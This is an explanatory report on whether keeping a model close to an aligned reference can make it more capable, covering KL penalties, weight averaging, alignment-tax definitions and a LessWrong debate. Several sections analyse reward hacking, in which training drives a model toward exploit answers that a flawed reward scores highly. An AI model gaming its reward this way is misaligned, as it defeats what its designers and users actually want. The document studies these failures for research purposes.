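# When Holding a Model Close to an Aligned Reference Made It More Capable

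## What an alignment tax is, and what would make it negative

An alignment tax is the ability an AI model loses when it is trained to be safer or better behaved. Researchers usually expect the tax to be positive, meaning that a model that learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests gets somewhat worse at other tasks, such as translation. In some experiments, however, researchers held a model close to a reference model during training, or averaged the two afterwards, and the result scored higher than the same model trained freely. The tax is negative when the aligned or constrained model is the more capable one. According to the forum essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term.

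"Aligned" has no single agreed meaning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took it to mean helpful, honest and harmless, which is a common working definition. They noted that these aims can conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something harmful. The definition matters for the tax because the aims overlap with ability to different degrees. Helpfulness overlaps heavily, since a model that cannot do a task cannot help with it, while harmlessness overlaps much less.

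### How training shapes a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law, plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

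The two kinds of further training that matter most here are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used both at OpenAI to turn the pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

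The reward model's score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designers want, and the two can diverge if training optimises the proxy hard enough. Some newer training avoids a learned proxy by using a verifiable reward, which comes from checking a maths result or running a program's tests, for example.

To limit the damage from an imperfect proxy, Ouyang and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its fine-tuned starting point. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained model P and a reference model Q, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible outputs, and it equals zero when the two distributions match. A coefficient, β (beta), sets the penalty's strength, so training maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence.

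Suppose the reference model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" half the time, and the trained model answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the shift raises the average reward by 0.4. The penalty is β times the divergence. When β is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.037, so the shift is still a net gain. When β is 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain in reward, so training settles closer to the reference. The order of the two models also matters, since swapping them gives a divergence of 0.51. RLHF usually puts the trained model first, which, as Lambert explains, heavily penalizes outputs that the reference would almost never give.

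Weight interpolation keeps a model close to the reference without adding a penalty to training. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and the lists of two models line up if the models have the same design and were trained from the same starting model. Researchers can therefore mix the two after training by taking a weighted mean of each pair of numbers. If a weight is 0.2 in the reference and 0.6 in the trained model, it is 0.4 in the halfway mixture. This method is also called weight averaging, and an average of several fine-tuned models is called a model soup.

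### What the tax measures, and against what

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike (2022), who co-led the InstructGPT project, separated three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researcher time, computing and payments to human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a pretrained model is aligned enough to use. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and reported that the first full round of alignment training took about nine months. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a parallel division into performance, cost and date competitiveness.

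This report is about the performance tax. If a technique raised a model's scores but was slow and expensive, its performance tax would be negative and the other two would be positive.

Leike defined the performance tax separately for each capability. If the pretrained model scores Z on a capability and the aligned model scores less, the difference is a tax. He also proposed measuring the tax as the extra compute the aligned model needs when answering to get back to Z. If a model always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In his second example, the model generates four answers on a tenth of the tasks. The post gives this tax as 40%, but the extra compute is 30%. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and called this a negative performance tax.

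His baseline was the pretrained model. Many of the experiments with KL penalties and weight averaging instead use the unconstrained baseline, which is the same model after the same training without the penalty or the averaging. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the tax. In the following example, which uses invented scores, a constrained model scores 67 on a maths test, and its tax is the comparison model's score minus 67.

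| Comparison model | Its score | Tax on the constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 55 | −12 |
| Reference model (instruction-tuned) | 70 | +3 |
| Unconstrained baseline | 62 | −5 |

Here free training lowered the model's maths score from 70 to 62, and the constraint prevented more than half of that loss. A paper could truthfully report that staying close to the reference made the model more capable than free training did, even though the best maths model available was the reference itself, before any of this training. A negative tax against the unconstrained baseline is therefore a weaker result than it sounds unless the constrained model also beats its reference.

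The measured size of an alignment tax depends on which model is used as the baseline. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the full set of helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference judgements, lowered its average on five benchmarks by 5.35 points and raised its alignment score by 3.76. The baseline model had already been through instruction training, so the 5.35-point drop measures only the effect of further alignment training and excludes any loss from the first round.

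The sign can also change from one test to the next. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports results for an adapter whose setting, λ, controls how strongly it aligns the model. Raising λ from 0 to 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B moved the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 59.78 to 60.01, a tax of −0.23. The score on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, fell from 57.01 to 54.74, a tax of +2.27. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, rose from 54.29 to 61.07, a tax of −6.78. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the GSM8K loss was far larger, from 82.22 to 65.50. TruthfulQA is the test closest to alignment itself, and the researchers thought the reward had probably taught the model truthfulness. If TruthfulQA counts as a test of ability, the tax there is negative almost by definition.

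Some definitions rule out a negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, treats the trade-off as something that varies with the training and the evaluation, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, found no earlier mathematical definition and proposed a geometric one. An experiment can show whether the tax is positive or negative only if the definition allows both and the comparison model is stated each time.

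Positive taxes remain common, and they need the same scrutiny. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining included material meant to improve alignment lost 2–4 percentage points on average across benchmarks. The researchers suggested that part of the loss may be due to their baseline data mixture, which had been tuned heavily on several of the same benchmarks, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores.

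### Which reference models are aligned

When a model held close to a reference does well, the reference's alignment can explain the result only if the reference was aligned, and many were not. The references in use fall into four types.

- **Pretrained models** have had no alignment training. If staying close to one preserves ability, the likely reason is that it preserves what pretraining taught.
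- **Instruction-tuned models** have learned from example answers and sometimes from preferences. Lambert describes this as the most common reference in RLHF. Such a model is aligned in part, mostly on the side of helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, put helpfulness to the user first during training, even where a request might be harmful, and gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.
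- **Safety-trained models** have also learned to refuse dangerous requests or to avoid deception, and developers use them as references when they fear that new training will undo this. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, used a KL penalty on alignment data for that purpose, and still found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment.
- **Earlier or averaged copies of the model itself** change as training goes on. A checkpoint from an hour ago is as aligned as the model was an hour ago, which may be hardly at all.

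Here, an aligned reference is a model that has been trained for helpfulness, honesty or safety. The safety-trained models qualify, and so do most instruction-tuned ones, with the reservation about helpfulness. A gain from staying close to a raw pretrained model, which has had no such training, shows that the constraint was useful but not that alignment was.

### The 2024 argument for a negative tax

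In September 2024, Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the company AE Studio, and his co-writers made the general case for expecting negative taxes in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk. The forum's reference entry, *alignment tax*, treats a tax of zero as the best possible outcome. The post proposes a better one, in which a system is more capable "by virtue of its alignment properties". The alignment must cause the gain in capability, so a higher score alone is not enough.

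Their reasoning was mainly strategic. Companies will build ever more capable AI whatever safety researchers prefer, so a safety technique that also raises ability will spread through competition, while one that reduces ability will need enforcement. Their existing example was RLHF, which researchers developed partly for safety and every leading laboratory adopted, probably for commercial reasons. They pointed out that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its pretrained version. They also cited Anthropic's early finding that RLHF improved the abilities of large models, and OpenAI's o1, whose gains in reasoning and safety they attributed to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that o1 was trained this way. More speculatively, the writers hoped for designs that build concern for other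 agents into an AI's basic workings.

Several commenters thought the argument confused two things. One held that in this setting "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same quality, since an AI that ignores its instructions is neither. On this view, the improvement from base GPT-4 to the finished product is little evidence about ability. There would be a real positive tax if the base model were reluctant to work but showed great competence with the right prompt and some luck, while the aligned model was reliable but mediocre.

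The InstructGPT study contains a partial test of this. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then gave GPT-3 a prefix with examples to get it to follow instructions. They chose the prefix through a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for good ones. With the prefix added, the figure fell to 71%. Measured from an even split, InstructGPT's lead shrank from 35 points to 21, so about two-fifths of it came from prompting GPT-3 badly. The rest of the lead remained, but preference ratings reward helpful behaviour directly, and the objection applies to them too.

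A second commenter distinguished a technique from the purpose it serves. If a laboratory told its raters to prefer helpful answers and ignore harmlessness, the commenter expected no loss of capability and perhaps a gain, because users often complain about refusals. RLHF would then have a negative tax only because raters reward helpfulness and good conduct in the same judgement. The post's writers accepted that some methods can serve either alignment or capability, but maintained that others inherently improve both, with RLHF the best current example. They added that refusals account for only a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base version. This does not fully answer the objection, because a comparison with the base model cannot isolate how training for harmlessness affects capability. That would require a comparison with a model given equal RLHF training for helpfulness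 alone.

One commenter objected that alignment work may improve capability on average while a safe transformative AI (one with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The writers accepted the distinction and said they were claiming only that if a technique makes systems safer and is also the best route to capability, people who care only about capability will adopt it, which would probably reduce the risk. This reply assumes that such a technique exists, which was the point in doubt. Another commenter argued that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same ability, money spent on alignment is still a tax. The writers answered that alignment might turn out to be the cheapest way to gain some capabilities.

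An argument from the theory of ideal agents also held that the tax must be positive in the limit, because an agent pursuing goal A will achieve less of A if it must also serve goal B. Rosenblatt answered that the agent's own goals should include the welfare of others, in which case alignment is no longer an outside demand, and suggested that important social skills may depend on such goals. That answer concerns a different agent, and one that cares about more things still has fewer resources to devote to each. Whether concern for others brings skills that make up the difference is an empirical question.

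The harshest criticism was that RLHF makes alignment worse because it trains away the visible failures and leaves researchers with nothing to study. The writers agreed that RLHF is far from perfect and may not scale, but they thought the criticism was wrong about current models, which without RLHF would explain to anyone how to make anthrax.

None of this settled whether negative taxes exist, but the exchange showed that the answer depends on what counts as ability and which model is used for comparison.

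### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

When a model held close to an aligned reference scores higher than its unconstrained baseline, there are three main ways to account for it.

The first is regularization, which means constraints that improve results on new data by stopping a model from fitting its training signal too closely. Lambert distinguishes two problems it can prevent in RLHF. In overfitting, the model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. In over-optimization, the model earns more proxy reward even on new examples, but the proxy no longer reflects what people want. Training can also overwrite older skills. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). A constraint that limits this divergence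 would then limit the loss, whether or not the starting model was well behaved.

The second possible explanation is measurement. The constrained model may only appear more capable because it kept the answer format that the scoring program expects, or because the researchers tuned its settings more carefully than the baseline's. Small differences are especially suspect. When Askell and colleagues put a long prompt of polite, helpful conversations in front of their models, scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, fell slightly, but changing the format of the test questions moved the scores much more.

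Shared structure is the hypothesis that safe behaviour and competence depend on some of the same internal features, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. For example, a feature that tracks whether a statement is true might help a model both to be honest and to answer factual questions. This is the only one of the three hypotheses in which the reference's alignment contributes to the capability gain, so it is the only one that would give a negative alignment tax in the causal sense used in the LessWrong post.

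Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One replaces the aligned reference with an equally capable unaligned model and keeps the rest of the training the same, including the limit on how far the model can move from its reference. The other keeps the aligned reference but improves the measurement, with better prompts, answer-checking that ignores format, and a properly tuned baseline.

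| Explanation | If an equally capable unaligned reference takes over | If the measurement improves |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization | The gain stays | The gain mostly stays |
| Measurement | The gain stays if the new reference has the same answer format, and may vanish otherwise | The gain shrinks or vanishes |
| Shared structure | The gain shrinks or vanishes | The gain stays |

The word "mostly" is needed because of early stopping. A fair test stops the unconstrained run at its best point, before over-optimization sets in, and by then the model has usually not moved far from where it began. A well-tuned baseline can therefore have some of the same regularization without an explicit penalty, which makes a real gain look smaller than it is. More than one of the explanations can also be true, with each accounting for part of the same result.

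The swap is the more informative experiment, but it is harder to run because unaligned models of equal ability are scarce. A pretrained model differs from an instruction-tuned one in answer format as well as alignment, so if the gain disappeared, the cause could be measurement or shared structure. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training may also reduce its ability. The closest match is probably a model trained with the same RLHF but with raters who judge only helpfulness. That model is still partly aligned under Anthropic's definition, so the swap would test whether harmlessness contributes to the gain, but not whether helpfulness does.

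## What the mathematics says about staying close to a reference model

Holding a model close to its reference limits how much proxy reward it can gain in training, but can increase the true reward. For KL penalties, a short derivation shows when this happens.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

Take a single prompt. Write q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) for the trained model's probability of the same answer, and r(y) for the answer's reward. Training looks for the p that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from q. Lambert derives the solution step by step. The divergence is an average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the trained model's own answers, so the whole objective is one average over those answers:

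average of [ r(y) − β × log(p(y)/q(y)) ]

Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) − r(y)/β. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into a single logarithm, and the quantity to minimize is the average of log[p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

That divisor is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum. Dividing each value by Z makes them add up to 1 and shifts the objective by log Z, a constant that does not depend on p. What remains is the KL divergence between p and the rescaled distribution, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The best p is therefore

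p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the model barely changes, but when β is small, the answer with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, adds that this solution is unique, and that any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the solution.

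*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about which answers are good and the exponentiated reward as evidence. Training then approximates the updated belief, and a small β gives the evidence a lot of weight.

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the trained model therefore does too, whatever the answer's reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model.

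### A worked example

Suppose the reference gives a right answer with probability 0.50, a wrong answer with probability 0.49, and an exploit, a bad answer that the reward model scores highly, with probability 0.01. The proxy rewards are 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and 2 for the exploit. Only the right answer has true value, so its probability is also the model's true reward. At β = 1 the three factors are e, 1 and e², which gives weights of 1.359, 0.49 and 0.074. These sum to 1.923, so the right answer's probability rises to 0.71.

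| β | Right | Wrong | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Right, if the exploit earned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.998 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy reward rises with each row down the table, while the true reward peaks at about β = 0.51 and then collapses. Early on, training mainly replaces wrong answers with right ones. Meanwhile, the odds of the exploit against the right answer start at 1 to 50 and grow by a factor of exp(1/β), so below β = 0.26 the exploit is more likely than the right answer.

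The last column shows the same training with a correct reward. The probability of a right answer rises steadily as β falls, so the penalty only lowers it. The constraint therefore helps in this example because the reward scores the exploit incorrectly and the reference model rarely produces it.

Whether the constrained model looks better or worse depends on which model it is compared with. In the row for β = 0.25, it reaches 0.47, which is far better than the model trained without the constraint, which ends near zero, but slightly worse than the reference model, which never had this training.

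How much the constraint can help depends on how often the reference model produces the exploit. With these rewards, the highest true reward at any β is R / (R + 2√(WE)), where R, W and E are the reference's probabilities for the right answer, the wrong answer and the exploit. In the example, that is 0.5/0.64, or 0.78. If the exploit's probability were 0.001, with R unchanged, the maximum would be 0.92. If it were 0.10, the maximum would be 0.56. Once the exploit is as likely as the wrong answer, any training on this reward makes the model worse.

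A weak reference causes a different problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a penalty toward a poor reference limits what the trained model can achieve, while loosening the penalty allows exploits. Under the formula, if the reference finds the right answer one time in a thousand and the exploit equally often, no value of β raises the probability of the right answer above 1.6%.

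The formula uses only the reference model's probabilities, so an unaligned model with the same three probabilities would give the same table. Alignment could still matter indirectly if training a model to be honest had made it less likely to cheat. The drop in the probability of cheating from 0.01 to 0.001 would then be a benefit of alignment, and it would raise the peak from 0.78 to 0.92 even if safety and competence shared no internal features. This complicates the experiment that replaces the aligned reference with an equally capable unaligned model. If the gain shrinks, the cause could be the loss of shared features or a replacement that cheats more often. To isolate the effect of shared features, the replacement has to match the aligned reference's rate of cheating as well as its capability.

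The same rise and fall occurs without training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n sampling, in which a model draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item most. In the example above, best-of-n returns a right answer when the n draws include at least one right answer and no exploit. That happens 50% of the time for n = 1, 93% for n = 6 and 37% for n = 100.

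Best-of-n peaks at 93%, well above the 78% that the best KL penalty reaches. It uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it doesn't matter that the exploit scores twice as much as the right answer. How well a KL penalty works, however, depends partly on the numerical scale of the reward, which may mean very little.

Khalaf and colleagues note that the true reward can also rise steadily, decline immediately, or fall and then recover as optimization gets stronger. If the true reward goes up and down repeatedly across outputs ranked by the proxy, the curve can be more complicated.

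### A guarantee for correlated proxies

In the example, every quantity is known, including the true reward of every answer. In practice, designers know at best that their proxy judges ordinary behavior reasonably well. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) made that an assumption and proved a guarantee from it.

Their setting is more general than answering a single prompt. An agent moves through a series of states and takes an action in each, and what counts is how often each pair of state and action comes up. The theorem needs two main conditions:

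- On the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, the proxy reward has a correlation r greater than zero with the true reward.
- The new policy never visits a pair that the reference never visits.

The proxy may be arbitrarily wrong about behavior that the reference model rarely or never shows. In a traffic example, average speed is a proxy for short journey times. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally, but automated cars can keep the highway fast by blocking the on-ramps, which makes journeys longer.

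Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. The theorem then gives

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

where both improvements are relative to the reference. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far two distributions are apart. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the ratio between the new and the old visit frequency, minus 1.

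The bound follows from splitting any proxy with correlation r into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. Any gain in proxy reward is a mixture of gains from these two parts. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, limits the gain from the remainder to √χ². Subtracting that worst case from the proxy improvement leaves the part that must have come from the true reward.

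The bound applies to the three-answer example because, for single replies, the visit frequencies are the answer probabilities. On the reference model's answers, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.92, which makes it a very good proxy by most standards. Optimizing it without constraint still drives the true reward to zero.

| β | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
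|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| 0.25 | 26.2 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 98.5 | −0.51 | −0.50 |

The theorem holds for any policy, however it was produced, including these KL-trained ones. But Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training should penalize √χ² directly, since that is the term in the bound. χ² grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favors answers that were rare under the reference. If a policy makes an answer 50 times as likely as the reference did, that answer enters the KL divergence as log 50, about 3.9, and χ² as 49. The χ² penalty mostly worked better in their experiments.

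They also recommend penalizing differences in the states an agent reaches as well as in the actions it takes, because slightly different choices at each step of a long task can lead to entirely new states. They proved that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a lower bound of this kind. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that writes one reply, but it returns when a model works through many steps with tools.

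A positive bound means that the constrained model improves on the reference, but it may still do worse than the unconstrained baseline. In the last column of the first table, where the reward is correct, every constrained model beats the reference and unconstrained training does better still. There may also be no policy for which the proxy gain exceeds the penalty term. In that case the bound is never positive, and the safe choice is to stay at the reference. Evaluating the bound requires an estimate of r, and therefore some knowledge of the true reward on the reference's behavior.

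Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimized against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Their bound is r × proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy improvement)²), in the same units. In the example, it guarantees +0.21 at β = 1, which equals the actual change. The two match because, with only three answers, only two true rewards fit the known correlation, mean and variance, and the real one happens to be the worse of them.

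Liu and colleagues state explicitly that outside the second condition, for outputs the reference model never produces, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so it formally satisfies the condition. The protection then comes entirely from χ², which becomes enormous when training makes common the strings that were very unlikely under the reference model.

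### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that for some kinds of reward error, the penalty grows too slowly to protect the true reward at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

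The proxy reward is modeled as the true reward plus an error, and the question is how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example. Very large values are far rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve.

The first theorem holds for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite average. For any target average, however high, and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference, however small, some distribution reaches that average within that limit. The proof constructs one by shifting a small probability, c/t, onto values above a large threshold t, which raises the average by at least about c. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how rare such values were in the reference distribution. With a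 heavy tail, this goes to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−x) in the light-tailed case, and c is 10.

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

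In the heavy-tailed case, a policy that behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time collects at least 10 extra units of proxy reward for almost no penalty. It gains almost no true reward because its behavior has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference's as the KL divergence goes to zero, even while the proxy reward goes to infinity. The formula for the optimum also fails here because Z, the reference's average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β for a heavy-tailed reward.

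The final column applies a chi-squared penalty to the same maneuver. If the error has finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can shift for a given χ², which closes the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes a close relative of χ². A fixed Rényi budget prevents unlimited reward inflation for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

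If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. This result can fail if the error and the true reward are not independent. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero whatever the true reward is, but varies only when the true reward is moderate. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects for large errors, and the average true reward ends up where it was before selection.

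*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) contains a worse case, in which the error tends to be largest where the true quality is lowest. Maximizing the proxy then drives the true quality to its minimum, so optimization is worse than doing nothing. Both examples show that knowing how heavy the tail is is not enough to predict how much harm over-optimization will do.

The theorem shows that, with heavy tails, bad policies exist within any KL budget, but Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training was more likely to move far from the reference than to find one. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for the larger model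 on random text. They also searched for strings with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

A reward with an upper limit, such as a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, cannot fail in this way. But an upper limit does not prevent ordinary over-optimization. In the three-answer example, no reward exceeds 2, and the true reward still collapses.

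Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well RLHF has worked, because real reward errors are probably not independent of true quality. Something else about the reward models, or about how training proceeds, must be contributing.

### Safety and capability as directions

The results so far concern a proxy reward and a true one, and are not specific to safety. Young models the alignment tax directly, in a setting where safety and capability can share structure.

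The analysis assumes that a network encodes concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, a common working hypothesis in interpretability research. Moving the activations along the safety direction, which has length 1, makes the model safer. The capability direction is the one that raises performance fastest on a capability such as maths, and the angle between the two directions is α. Alignment training shifts the activations by a vector of length at most B, a limit that the KL penalty sets. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far this shift goes in the safety direction, and the capability gain, ΔC, is how far it goes in the capability direction.

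For a given change in capability, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

This is the frontier, the set of best available combinations. Young also defines a tax rate, which for a single capability is the square of cos α. It runs from 0, when the two directions are perpendicular, to 1, when they lie along the same line.

Suppose that training spends the whole budget on safety. The shift then points straight along the safety direction, so ΔS equals B and ΔC equals B × cos α. With a budget of 1, the results are:

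| Angle α | Change in capability at maximum safety | Most safety with capability unchanged | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At 60°, the safest model is more capable than the one it started from, which is a negative alignment tax. At 120°, the safest model is less capable by the same amount. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, but not whether making the model safer raises or lowers its capability.

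At α = 0° the frontier equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC. Safety can't change without capability changing too, but each unit of safety gained adds a unit of capability, which is the best possible case. Young misinterprets this, describing α near 0° as an "entangled regime" in which safety gains reduce capability nearly one for one, and calling it "the hard problem". That description fits 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC.

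The slip matters in practice because Young proposes measuring these rates before training to predict which abilities will suffer. An ability about to improve could trigger the same warning as one about to decline. Reporting the plain cosine would fix this.

A corollary in the paper, headed "Negative tax", also needs careful reading. It holds fixed the part of the shift that affects capability. If that part points partly toward safety, the total safety gain is larger than the leftover budget alone would provide. At 60°, aiming for a capability gain of 0.5 leaves a budget of 0.87 for the perpendicular direction. That budget adds 0.75 to safety and the capability gain adds 0.25. The total is 1, compared with 0.87 when capability is unchanged. A capability gain above 0.87 results in a smaller safety gain than leaving capability unchanged.

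Young summarizes this as capability improvement subsidizing safety, but the corollary describes a negative tax only when the angle is below 90°. Its condition does not require capability to improve. At 120°, a capability loss of 0.5 also points partly toward safety and satisfies the condition equally well.

The theory also separates two reasons for overlap. Some directions overlap because a network has more concepts to store than it has dimensions. In a random arrangement with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two directions is typically about 1/64 in size, is as likely to be positive as negative, and shrinks as models grow. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and persist at any model size. Young's example is that persuasive and manipulative writing both depend on modeling what a reader believes. In these terms, the shared-structure hypothesis is that some of the lasting overlaps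 between safety and capability are positive, which the theory allows but gives no reason to expect.

The geometry suggests that the effect of a constraint should depend on the angle. Suppose a stronger KL penalty halves the budget from 1 to 0.5. At 120°, capability falls by 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the constrained model is more capable than the freely trained one but still less capable than the reference. At 60°, capability rises by 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the constraint halves the gain. So if alignment training raises capability through shared structure, holding the model closer to its starting point should reduce the gain.

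This analysis is a local approximation. It takes the safety direction as given, uses average behavior at one layer, and treats the KL penalty as a simple limit on distance, which is accurate only for small changes. Young notes that the analysis is consistent with several published findings, including results on weight averaging, but does not count them as evidence because many other models would fit them too.

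### From the optimum to a trained model

Actual training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a network small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The network had about 100,000 parameters and did 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the answer-checker accepted the right product and one designated wrong answer. Both earned the same reward, so under the formula the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same as in the starting model for any β, even as the penalty approaches zero. Before training, the wrong answer made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over problems.

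Li and colleagues then trained on the reward alone. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, its share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, its share ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs, and at three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. The formula treats each problem separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on a problem where an answer is rejected therefore makes that answer less likely on every problem, and training on one where it is accepted makes it more likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer affected the result.

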